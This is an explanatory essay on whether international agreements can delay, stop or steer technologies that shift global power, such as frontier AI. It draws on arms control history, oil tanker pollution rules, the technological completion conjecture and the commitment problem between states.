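# Whether international coordination can delay or shape technologies that shift global power

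## The question and its background

States and companies sometimes agree to limit a technology they could otherwise build or use freely. Governments have made such agreements about warships, nuclear material, poison gas and disease agents, with very uneven results, and some people now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). The question is whether such agreements can make a real difference to a power-shifting technology, meaning one that would markedly change what a state possessing it can compel others to accept. An agreement might delay the technology, steer it by changing which version people build or how they use it, or stop it for as long as the rule holds.

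The question became pressing in 2026 because of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of the companies building these systems signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, proposed three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each company would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

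### Whether a useful technology can be held back

Some people think international coordination is futile because a technology that is useful enough will get built whatever anyone signs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue this in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs. They describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. They argue that once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and it matters little who. Their main evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same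 day in 1876. Societies with no contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, separately developed irrigation, street grids and tax bureaucracies.

Barnett and colleagues also address the obvious counterexamples. Regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job. No country has pursued human cloning, but cloning would take decades or longer to bring a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the fair test is a technology that does something nothing else can do, and they point to nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to prevent it. Their conclusion is narrower than their title. "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible," they write of such a technology, but they deny that humanity can forgo it.

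Others read the history differently. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects dozens of technologies that states or companies delayed, abandoned or never built, among them radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He also cites nuclear weapons, counting roughly 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. Only nine states had nuclear weapons in 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Maas adds that counts of abandoned or unbuilt technologies probably run low, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent, while technologies that nobody built get little mention, if they leave any record.

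A related argument is that economic incentives drive technology less strongly than the inevitability view requires. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illness at the time. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of similar cases, includes geoengineering, with an estimated value of one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. A reply to Barnett and colleagues on the Cosmos Institute's blog argues instead that people should steer the technology by building an AI counterpart to renewable energy, a version that leaves humans in charge of their future.

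Much of this evidence, on both sides, bears only loosely on coordination. No government was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their simultaneous invention shows what happens when nobody objects. Many of the abandoned projects were dropped because of cost, bureaucratic quarrels or doubts that they would work. Maas acknowledges this, and finds only a few cases where worry about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. The harder and more specific disagreement is about whether states can jointly hold back something they badly want, and for how long. Even a short delay could be valuable. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years spent on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk. Barnett and colleagues see delay mostly as a loss, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth.

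### Forms of coordination

In 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this definition to AI. Such cooperation need not involve a treaty, and its forms differ in who is bound, who checks compliance and who makes decisions.

The loosest form of coordination is an informal understanding. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice genes from one organism into another organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and later agreed on guidelines that ruled certain experiments out. Compliance with the moratorium was voluntary, and no inspectors visited their laboratories. States also reach informal understandings, sometimes without putting them into words. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*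 (2022), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts such tacit agreements among the successes of arms control.

A supplier group is a set of states that agree on common export limits for sensitive goods, usually without a treaty. Much of its work concerns dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, lists industrial items that could also contribute significantly to a nuclear explosive. The Australia Group, a parallel body for chemical and biological weapons, describes itself as an informal arrangement whose participants take on no legally binding obligations. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) recounts that states set it up in 1985, after United Nations investigators looking into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that ingredients and equipment had come from Western countries. The group's 42 states and the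 European Union agree on shared control lists by consensus, and each government then grants or refuses export licences under its own law. The controls most affect buyers outside the group, who have no vote in it. Developing states have long objected to such export control arrangements, and China has brought three resolutions on the subject to the UN General Assembly.

A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 189 parties, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A treaty need not provide for verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. This one has no formal verification system, as the NTI, a non-profit organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, points out. The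 parties consult one another, take voluntary steps to build confidence, and can complain to the UN Security Council. The parties themselves, who meet at review conferences, decide how to interpret the text.

An international organisation is a standing body with its own staff, budget and decision rules. States usually create one by treaty, as they did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). NACWC's *Technical Secretariat*, a page from India's national authority for the chemical weapons treaty, explains that the organisation's permanent staff have a specific mandate to carry out verification. Doubts about whether a state is complying go to an Executive Council of member states, which the OPCW describes as the main place for resolving them. Member governments still make the political decisions, but they do so with reports from inspectors who work for all of them.

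These forms do not rank neatly from weak to strong. Scharre writes in *Army of None*, in a passage reprinted by BlueDot Impact, that states have routinely broken binding treaties and have sometimes held back without any agreement. In Scharre's view, states hold back mostly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. A written rule helps by giving all sides the same limit to observe, and it helps most when that limit is simple, since "no gas" is easier to keep to than "some gas".

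### The case for coordination in six premises

The argument that coordination can delay or shape a power-shifting technology rests on six premises.

1. When and in what form a technology arrives depends on choices.
2. Powerful states can come to prefer joint limits on a power-shifting technology.
3. The leading group, meaning the actors at or near the front who could agree to limit the technology, is small and well ahead of outsiders.
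4. The leading group can hold outsiders back or bring them in.
5. The parties can check compliance at tolerable risk.
6. Some body can run the agreement and keep it going.

The dispute over inevitability is about the premise on choices. The others are just as open to challenge.

Scharre and Lamberth treat powerful states' willingness to accept limits on a weapon as a balance between wanting to have it and wanting to deny it to rivals. They draw on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor in whether control succeeds, and that states resist giving up uniquely valuable weapons. By that standard, a power-shifting technology should be nearly the hardest to control. But states also have reasons not to race for one. The states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 mainly wanted to avoid an expensive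 arms race. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest a further motive for a leader. Rivals may take extreme preventive action if they merely believe that American AI will tip the balance of power, so the United States could gain security by showing restraint. Willingness also depends on the terms of a deal, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place.

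Agreement is easier when few parties are involved. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded several arms control treaties despite their hostility, and Gan notes that a pause between two leading AI powers would likewise have few players and a large shared stake. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries belong to the leading group, that gap affects how they bargain with each other, but how long they could safely pause together depends on the follower lag, the time outsiders need to reach the leaders' current capabilities.

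Leaders who want to hold outsiders back need something to withhold, and for AI the main candidate is compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. Compute comes from specialised chips that few firms can make, and the United States already limits exports of the most advanced ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on AI far more capable than people. It judges that a deal between the United States and China would be enough to bring in other developers, or to suppress their work until it posed no threat. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also sees compute as a real source of leverage but expects it to weaken, because as algorithms improve, the same chips yield more capable systems and any compute outside control can do more. *The Closing Window* (2026)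 examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI altogether.

Checking compliance is risky because the openness that would reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces. Scharre and Lamberth give this as one reason why arms control is rare. AI adds a further difficulty because governments can monitor access to compute much more easily than research on algorithms.

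An agreement also needs somebody to run it and decide when its limits should change. Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. States have let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors into their nuclear sites, which is the nearest precedent for giving an outside body a role in such sensitive matters. Carlsmith thinks approving new AI development would be harder than forbidding it, because a multinational body might have to share algorithms and other secrets among its members to judge what is safe.

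If all six premises hold, the leading states can delay or steer a power-shifting technology, and can sustain their agreement despite cheating by members and competition from outsiders. Stopping the technology would also require the premises to stay true indefinitely. The premises do not imply that states will use this ability, or that they should. Carlsmith favours trying hard to build the capacity for restraint, but worries that international limits could concentrate power or unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes.

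Less ambitious forms of coordination need fewer of the premises. Leaders can pause without doing anything about outsiders if the pause is shorter than the follower lag. Members of a supplier group have to agree on what to withhold from others, but they do not need to limit themselves or set up a central inspectorate. A treaty without inspectors can still set a common rule, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, though its parties have less warning if somebody cheats. Shared safety standards may need little policing where each developer would want them anyway. But all these arrangements depend on the premise that choices affect when a technology arrives or what form it takes.

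## Delaying, stopping and steering a technology

The premise that choices matter covers three outcomes, and a measure can achieve one of them without achieving the others. Delay is how much later a capability first arrives, anywhere in the world, than it would have without the measure. If a capability arrives in 2040 instead of 2035 because of a measure, the delay is five years. If a leading company pauses for two years while a rival six months behind carries on, the pause delays the capability by only six months.

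Stopping a technology has no planned end, and it can mean preventing people from using it as well as from building it. Steering lets people build and use the technology in some form. A 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons meant to blind people, and governments have shown little interest in such weapons since. But Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that weapon makers have developed other devices that dazzle people. The protocol seems to have stopped one weapon while steering the wider technology.

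Success or failure at one outcome is therefore weak evidence about the others. Decades of prohibition have not stopped people from making and taking recreational drugs, and criminals have invented new ones to get around the law. Yet the same laws drastically reduced scientific research into the drugs' uses. Sandberg thinks this is a general pattern. Researchers and businesses usually work in the open and want funding, so a ban affects them more than people who already break the law.

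### Two rules for oil tankers

Governments have tried two rules against the same kind of pollution from oil tankers, with very different results. Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater for ballast and wash out the rest. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tank walls, and the captain discharged the mixture before reaching port. An average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, according to *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995). Together, tankers discharged at least a million tons a year, twice as much as entered the sea from accidents.

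The first rule limited how much oil captains could discharge. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a tanker near a coast can release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it can release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. The total for a voyage must not exceed one 15,000th of the tanker's cargo capacity, or one 30,000th for newer ships (National Academies, *Oil in the Sea III*, 2003). The second rule required large tankers built before 1980 to have either separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater out of the cargo tanks, or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the separate tanks, and later ones needed both.

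The discharge limits should have done better than the equipment rule if cost were all that mattered. By Mitchell's figures, careful handling could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, while separate ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage. Oil and shipping companies generally supported the limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule and agreed to it largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

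From 1954 to 1978, when governments relied on discharge limits, tankers discharged roughly three to thirty times the legal amount of oil. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, take this figure from Mitchell's research, which also found "almost perfect" compliance with a rule requiring owners to fit equipment. The two findings are not directly comparable, because one measures oil discharged and the other measures how many owners fitted the equipment, but the contrast is still very large. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) attributes it to the design of the rules, because both rules applied to the same countries over the same period.

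The equipment rule was much easier to enforce. Catching an illegal discharge usually required a patrol ship or aircraft, and for some violations only the state where the tanker was registered could prosecute. But inspectors in any port could see whether a ship had the right tanks, and port authorities could detain it if it did not. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine.

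Governments thus steered the design of ships after failing to control what crews did at sea. The discharge limits were less successful than the design rules but more ambitious, since full compliance with them would have ended nearly all oil pollution from tankers. Nobody tried to delay or stop the tanker trade, so the case does not show that governments could have done so. The stakes were also money and clean beaches, and no state had to give up a military advantage.

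Even excellent compliance may achieve little, because states tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy music. They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, had little depth. It cut the number of launchers but would have allowed the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both already planned, so both could have complied fully without delaying anything. The tanker equipment rule looks deeper, because owners had little reason to spend $5 million on tanks that earned them nothing.

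### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of the inevitability claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The argument does not require a race between rivals. Even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, people may reach it through work on something else, or instruments and general knowledge may improve until the direct route takes very little effort.

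Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, perhaps because of a permanent worldwide ban, even though research continued in other fields. The conjecture is a serious challenge to stopping a technology, since a ban would have to hold while the banned capability became cheaper and easier to get.

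The conjecture is compatible with delay because it has no deadline. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that the tools of Babbage's time were probably precise enough to build it. A gap of more than 160 years is consistent with the conjecture, but it fits poorly with the stronger claim by Barnett and colleagues that somebody soon takes the next step once the prerequisites exist.

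Steering is also compatible with it. Bostrom allows that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Sandberg gives examples of how order could matter. There was no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas. If people had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, they might have settled beyond Earth before nuclear war became possible.

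Bostrom and Sandberg draw from this a strategy called differential technology development, which means advancing technologies that reduce risk and holding back those that increase it. A ten-year delay would be much more valuable if people used it to develop a defence. Sandberg also thinks the conjecture is a reason to try to prove it wrong. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive plants, but some future weapon of similar power might not, and a civilisation that eventually acquires every possible capability would acquire that weapon too.

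### What held technologies back

Maas's list of restrained technologies on Verfassungsblog also shows that useful technologies are often delayed for a long time. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device for passing thread across a loom, was introduced in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Political and bureaucratic infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles. Most of these technologies eventually arrived, so the delays don't refute the completion conjecture.

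These examples provide little evidence about deliberate restraint. The research group AI Impacts collects more relevant ones in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three case studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

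The first is geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reduce global warming. It might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of its estimated value. Opposition from activist groups and, mainly, a small community of climate scientists effectively prevented research. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed the technology, because the costs of warming are not yet very high, but thinks this cannot explain the lack of research. The taboo on research was fragile. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, published an article on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years.

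Domestic politics has restricted nuclear power. Italy banned it, while safety regulation in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Many countries have lost a lot through such restrictions, sometimes tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives. Korzekwa suggests that regulators can hold out against gains of this size partly because people blame them if they approve something that goes wrong, but give them little credit when it goes well. The restrictions varied by country, and France built plants much more readily than Italy did.

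In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier, saving thousands of lives. But researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after several vaccines had gone through ordinary testing and won approval. Medical ethics was the main restraint, and the boards that review research on people enforced it. They limited the use of this method without a general ban, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

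An international agreement was not the main cause in any of these three cases. Agreements may have mattered more for military weather modification. The United States tried seeding clouds during the Vietnam War, and a 1977 convention prohibits weather modification for military purposes if its effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. Maas credits treaties with ending the Vietnam-era programmes. However, Sandberg describes the technology as limited and unreliable, and says militarily useful weather control still does not exist. The convention may have discouraged later attempts, but states gave up little by accepting it. Similarly, Sandberg thinks bans on human reproductive cloning have held simply because few people want it.

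Some of Maas's other examples involve weapons that governments wanted more. The United States decided against nuclear-powered cruise missiles, unusual ways of delivering nuclear warheads and space-based missile defences. Maas attributes these decisions to treaty commitments and concern about risk. These cases are closer to power-shifting technology and suggest that agreements can contribute to restraint. But a government can have several reasons for cancelling a difficult weapon, and it is hard to tell which would have been enough alone.

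Sandberg's survey of bans similarly suggests that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, or have strong reasons to get it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but anyone could copy the algorithms and send them abroad. None of the bans Sandberg examined prevented every violation. This makes bans a less reliable way to stop a technology that a single violator could use disastrously, though an imperfect ban may still cause a long delay.

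### Why the record is hard to read

AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint, which is a reasonable way to learn whether restraint is possible and how it works, but cannot show how often it succeeds. Estimating that would require a list of all the technologies that people seriously tried to restrain, including the failed attempts. Maas's list has the same limitation, though it probably also omits some restrained technologies because they left no record.

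It is also hard to know whether an abandoned technology would have worked. If a state gives up a weapon because of the risks, later observers may assume that it was never feasible, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had been. Maas warns that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. The opposite mistake is just as easy, since a government can claim that it cancelled a failing project on principle. Military weather control could have been abandoned out of restraint or because it didn't work.

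Restraint can also affect the evidence about whether a technology is worthwhile. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity reduced the cost of building plants by a roughly constant proportion. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs, both directly and by leaving engineers with fewer plants to learn from. Politics therefore helped make nuclear power expensive, which people might overlook today if they conclude that it lost because of its cost. Similarly, nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, partly because opponents have blocked experiments. Those opponents cite the lack of evidence when they argue against experiments.

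A technology can be worth a trillion dollars to society but much less to anyone able to build it. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell, and Pfizer might have earned little more by finishing its vaccine earlier. Korzekwa considers this gap the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The gap matters a great deal for power-shifting technology, because a state that gets a decisive weapon keeps much of the benefit for itself.

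Delay is also hard to measure because researchers cannot observe when a technology would otherwise have arrived and have to estimate the date. Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions when the states signed an agreement, or projecting forward from the trend just before. Both methods can mislead. The START treaty between Washington and Moscow cut nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, a large change from the two sides' earlier behaviour. But the Soviet Union collapsed, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what Russia would have done without a treaty. An estimate of delay is best given as a range, with some explanation of the alternative history it assumes.

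### Acting early or late

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to try to delay or steer a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to control, but people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control is slow and expensive.

Collingridge's dilemma is mainly about how hard it is to foresee a technology's effects early on and to change the technology later. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, adds the difficulty of getting states to agree. When a technology is new, a few countries usually have most of the laboratories, experts and patents. If the technology benefits those countries and harms others, they will want to keep developing it, while the others will want strict rules. States with advanced cyberweapons are less keen on international controls than states without them, and countries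 with strong biotechnology industries prefer looser rules for genetically modified crops.

Uncertainty makes agreement harder still. Governments may not know what harm a new technology could do, whether engineers can make it work or whether it will be profitable. They therefore struggle to judge what they would gain from a deal, and may disagree about it even when their interests are similar. For both reasons, Rabitz expects early international rules to be shallow, and often just declarations or voluntary guidelines.

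Both problems tend to ease with time, as other countries catch up and evidence accumulates. By then, however, there may be lock-in, which means that a technology becomes harder to change as industries, rules and habits form around it. Companies have built factories, workers have learned skills and ministries have made plans that depend on it. States can then agree on stronger rules, but they have less reason to change what the rules require. Rabitz therefore expects them to make existing guidelines legally binding without changing much of the content.

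Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is Rabitz's example of a technology at the early stage. Products are only slowly reaching the market, and Rabitz sees no sign of lock-in yet. Most research takes place in a few industrialised countries and China. Poorer countries have asked for access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has opposed rules that would burden its companies or weaken their patents. The results so far are modest. The World Health Organization has issued voluntary guidelines on genetically modified mosquitoes, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have discussed synthetic biology without agreeing on specific rules, and parties to the main biodiversity treaty have mostly restated existing commitments.

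Nuclear power is the late case. Reactors operated in 32 countries by 2024, and governments knew much more about accidents, waste and costs than they had in the 1950s. International safety rules became stronger. Within a year of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on treaties on reporting accidents and helping one another respond. They adopted a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994 and another on spent fuel and radioactive waste in 1997. But these treaties largely made existing voluntary standards binding. The 1994 convention has weak provisions on reporting and compliance, and does not clearly oblige states to close unsafe reactors. Rabitz argues that such limited change after a shock as large as Chernobyl is a sign of lock-in.

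That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Governments may not want foreign inspectors to have control over their power stations, which would have been just as true in 1955. Rabitz's conclusion also depends on a comparison with the stronger treaties that states would have made without lock-in, and nobody can observe those. At least in this case, national politics could overcome the industry's entrenched position even though diplomacy could not. Italy banned nuclear power and American regulation transformed the cost of building it, while international rules were changing slowly.

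Oil tankers are another partial exception. Shipping was a mature industry in 1978, yet governments switched from limiting discharges to requiring equipment, which changed both the substance of the rules and their legal force. They made this easier by requiring less of existing ships than of new ones. Regulators get new chances to steer an industry when it regularly replaces its equipment, even after it has matured. Rabitz accepts that results will vary with the technology and the design of the rules, so the theory is better read as a tendency than a law.

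Rabitz's theory is also in some tension with the idea that a small leading group makes coordination easier. When a few states have most of a technology, they may agree more easily among themselves but less easily with everyone else. The negotiations on synthetic biology show the difficulty of wider agreement, because they included many countries with little capacity of their own. Rabitz also mentions a long tradition of research on small groups that agree among themselves and have the leverage to create rules that eventually benefit others.

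### Provisional rules

A rule that expires or comes up for review after a fixed period should ease the part of the dilemma that comes from uncertainty. States could act early on weak evidence and correct the rule as they learn more, and a government risks less by accepting a temporary limit. Such a rule helps less with uneven capacities, because a leading state still gives something up when it accepts a limit, and it has more reason to refuse renewal if its lead becomes more valuable. Other states could make the limit worthwhile by offering concessions on an unrelated subject, such as trade. Rabitz thinks such exchanges can sometimes produce ambitious agreements, but they also complicate negotiations.

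Even provisional rules can become locked in. States usually strengthen a regime by building on its existing rules, so a voluntary guideline adopted as a stopgap may become the model for the eventual treaty, as happened with nuclear safety. A review date gives governments an opportunity to change direction, but it only helps if they want to.

Much probably depends on what the rule allows people to build before its first review. If it only requires companies to report what they are doing, the industry can grow so much by then that changing course is expensive. A limit on deployment leaves governments more options. But if it also blocks research, they may reach the review knowing little more than when they started, as has happened with geoengineering. This suggests limiting large-scale use while allowing small studies of the risks. The approach works less well if research can produce the dangerous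 capability. Korzekwa raises a version of this problem for AI, where the line between testing a system and deploying it is unclear.

The effect of a temporary limit also depends on the default at the end of its period. If the limit lapses unless every party renews it, states can join more easily, but any one of them can end it, so the delay may be short. If it continues until every party agrees to lift it, it could come close to stopping the technology, but one state can keep it in place indefinitely, and governments that foresee this may refuse to sign.

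## Technologies that shift power between states

A technology can be very dangerous without changing what one state can force others to accept. An AI system that helped terrorists make a new disease would threaten every government but give none an advantage over the others. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects most of the security harm from advanced AI to be of this kind.

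A technology can also make a country rich without letting it dictate to others. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, a determined major power could have overrun such a country unless it had a strong ally. Now North Korea's nuclear forces make an invasion too risky. To dictate to a nuclear-armed state, a country would need to destroy the state's weapons in a first strike or defend itself almost perfectly against them. Fearon doubts that AI will make either possible. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and could not realistically test the plan beforehand. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a technology could give someone power over them without making such a strike or defense possible.

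The shift in power also depends on who already has the technology. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. A belief that power is about to shift can provoke an attack even if it is mistaken.

### The commitment problem

Suppose states A and B equally share 100 units of benefits, such as territory and trade. A will soon have a technology that would let it demand 80. B could prevent this by starting a conflict now, which would keep the shares equal but make each side lose 10 units. B would end up with 40 by fighting and 20 by waiting, so it prefers to fight.

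Both would do better if A acquired the technology and still took only 50. Even a 60–40 split would leave B no worse off than fighting and A much better off. But A has to promise such a split before it has the technology and keep the promise afterwards, when breaking a promise to take 50 would gain it another 30. B can foresee this, so they face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a shift in power can lead to conflict even when both sides have complete information.

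B does not need to trust A completely to wait. If B thinks A will keep a promise to take only 50 with probability *p*, waiting is worth 50*p* + 20(1 − *p*). That is more than 40 if *p* is above two-thirds, so B will wait if it puts the chance of exploitation below one in three, whether because it trusts A or because it doubts that the technology will work. If fighting did more than 30 in damage to each side, B would never start a conflict in this example, which is one reason to expect nuclear-armed states to hesitate.

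Parties keep many agreements because they fear retaliation, but this fear deters violations only if the injured party could still retaliate afterward. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a single violation involving a sufficiently powerful technology could make retaliation impossible.

### The substitute objection

The commitment problem suggests that states will struggle to limit the technologies that matter most to them, and history gives this some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. They argue that major powers have accepted limits only when the weapon was of little use or something else did the same job.

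The Biological Weapons Convention is one example. Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts thought biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent effect beside the hydrogen bomb. Similarly, the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting nuclear weapons in space by the time they agreed in 1967 not to do so. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it anyway.

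Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways to govern a technology by who enforces the rules and whether they apply to its development, spread or use. They think professional norms and separate national standards are too weak for technologies that could shift the balance of power. That leaves four arrangements that might work for military technology.

| Arrangement | Who has the technology | Nearest precedent | Main weakness |
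|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation plus norms of use | A few powers, which compensate others for going without | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The powers may keep racing one another |
| Verified limits | States and firms, up to a limit that somebody checks | Arms treaties with inspections | A cheat might gain a decisive lead before others can respond |
| International monopoly | One international body | A failed American proposal of 1946 for nuclear energy | One state might capture the body |
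| Hegemony | One actor with a lead that nobody can close | The brief American monopoly on nuclear weapons | Everyone else depends on the leader's restraint |

They consider non-proliferation the most feasible, because it lets the strongest states keep their advantage and usually needs less intrusive inspection. But it makes the world safe only if those states eventually have little reason to race. That happened to some extent with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and retaliate, more warheads added relatively little, and they could agree to limit them. If each advance in AI continues to offer a large military advantage, limiting the number of competitors will not be enough to make the world safe.

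None of the four arrangements removes the commitment problem entirely. Under non-proliferation, for example, countries without the technology have to trust those that have it, and under an international monopoly they have to trust whoever controls the organisation.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Missile defence is a good test of the objection because an effective defence would meet Fearon's standard: its owner could attack a nuclear-armed rival and survive the response. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to limit themselves to two defensive sites each, and they later lowered the limit to one.

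According to Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, American officials supported the treaty for conflicting reasons. The State Department and the government's arms control agency thought missile defences would make nuclear war more likely, and wanted to restrict them permanently. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American defences to become far better than Soviet ones, and initially wanted a dozen sites. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding just the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system any time soon, so they came to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level.

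Officials who saw missile defence as an American advantage also preserved the option to pursue it later. The treaty allowed research on new types of defence, but not testing, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. By the late 1990s many American conservatives thought the technology was ready, and the small missile forces of hostile states gave them another reason to want it. Russia refused to amend the treaty to allow new deployments. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

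Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as support for their argument, since the United States gave up little by signing the treaty in 1972 and withdrew once missile defence began to look practical. That seems mostly right. The treaty lasted thirty years, but it probably delayed American deployment by much less. Congress was reluctant to fund missile defence at first, and the more advanced systems of the 1980s were not ready to test or deploy. The treaty may not have become the main obstacle until the late 1990s. Its effect on Soviet defences is harder to judge.

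A restriction can also appeal to people who expect to benefit from the technology later. Laird and Packard could accept a limit because they thought it would hold back a rival while American engineers developed the technology the two men wanted. Such an agreement may produce a useful delay, but some of its supporters will want to end it when the technology becomes valuable.

### Chemical weapons

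Chemical weapons fit the objection less well. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to destroy most of their large stockpiles, with inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues list the later Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for international verification and describe its inspections as intrusive. Yet they write that their list of treaties contains no verified limits that would constrain the major powers. That is an overstatement, because the major powers joined this convention and accepted its inspections.

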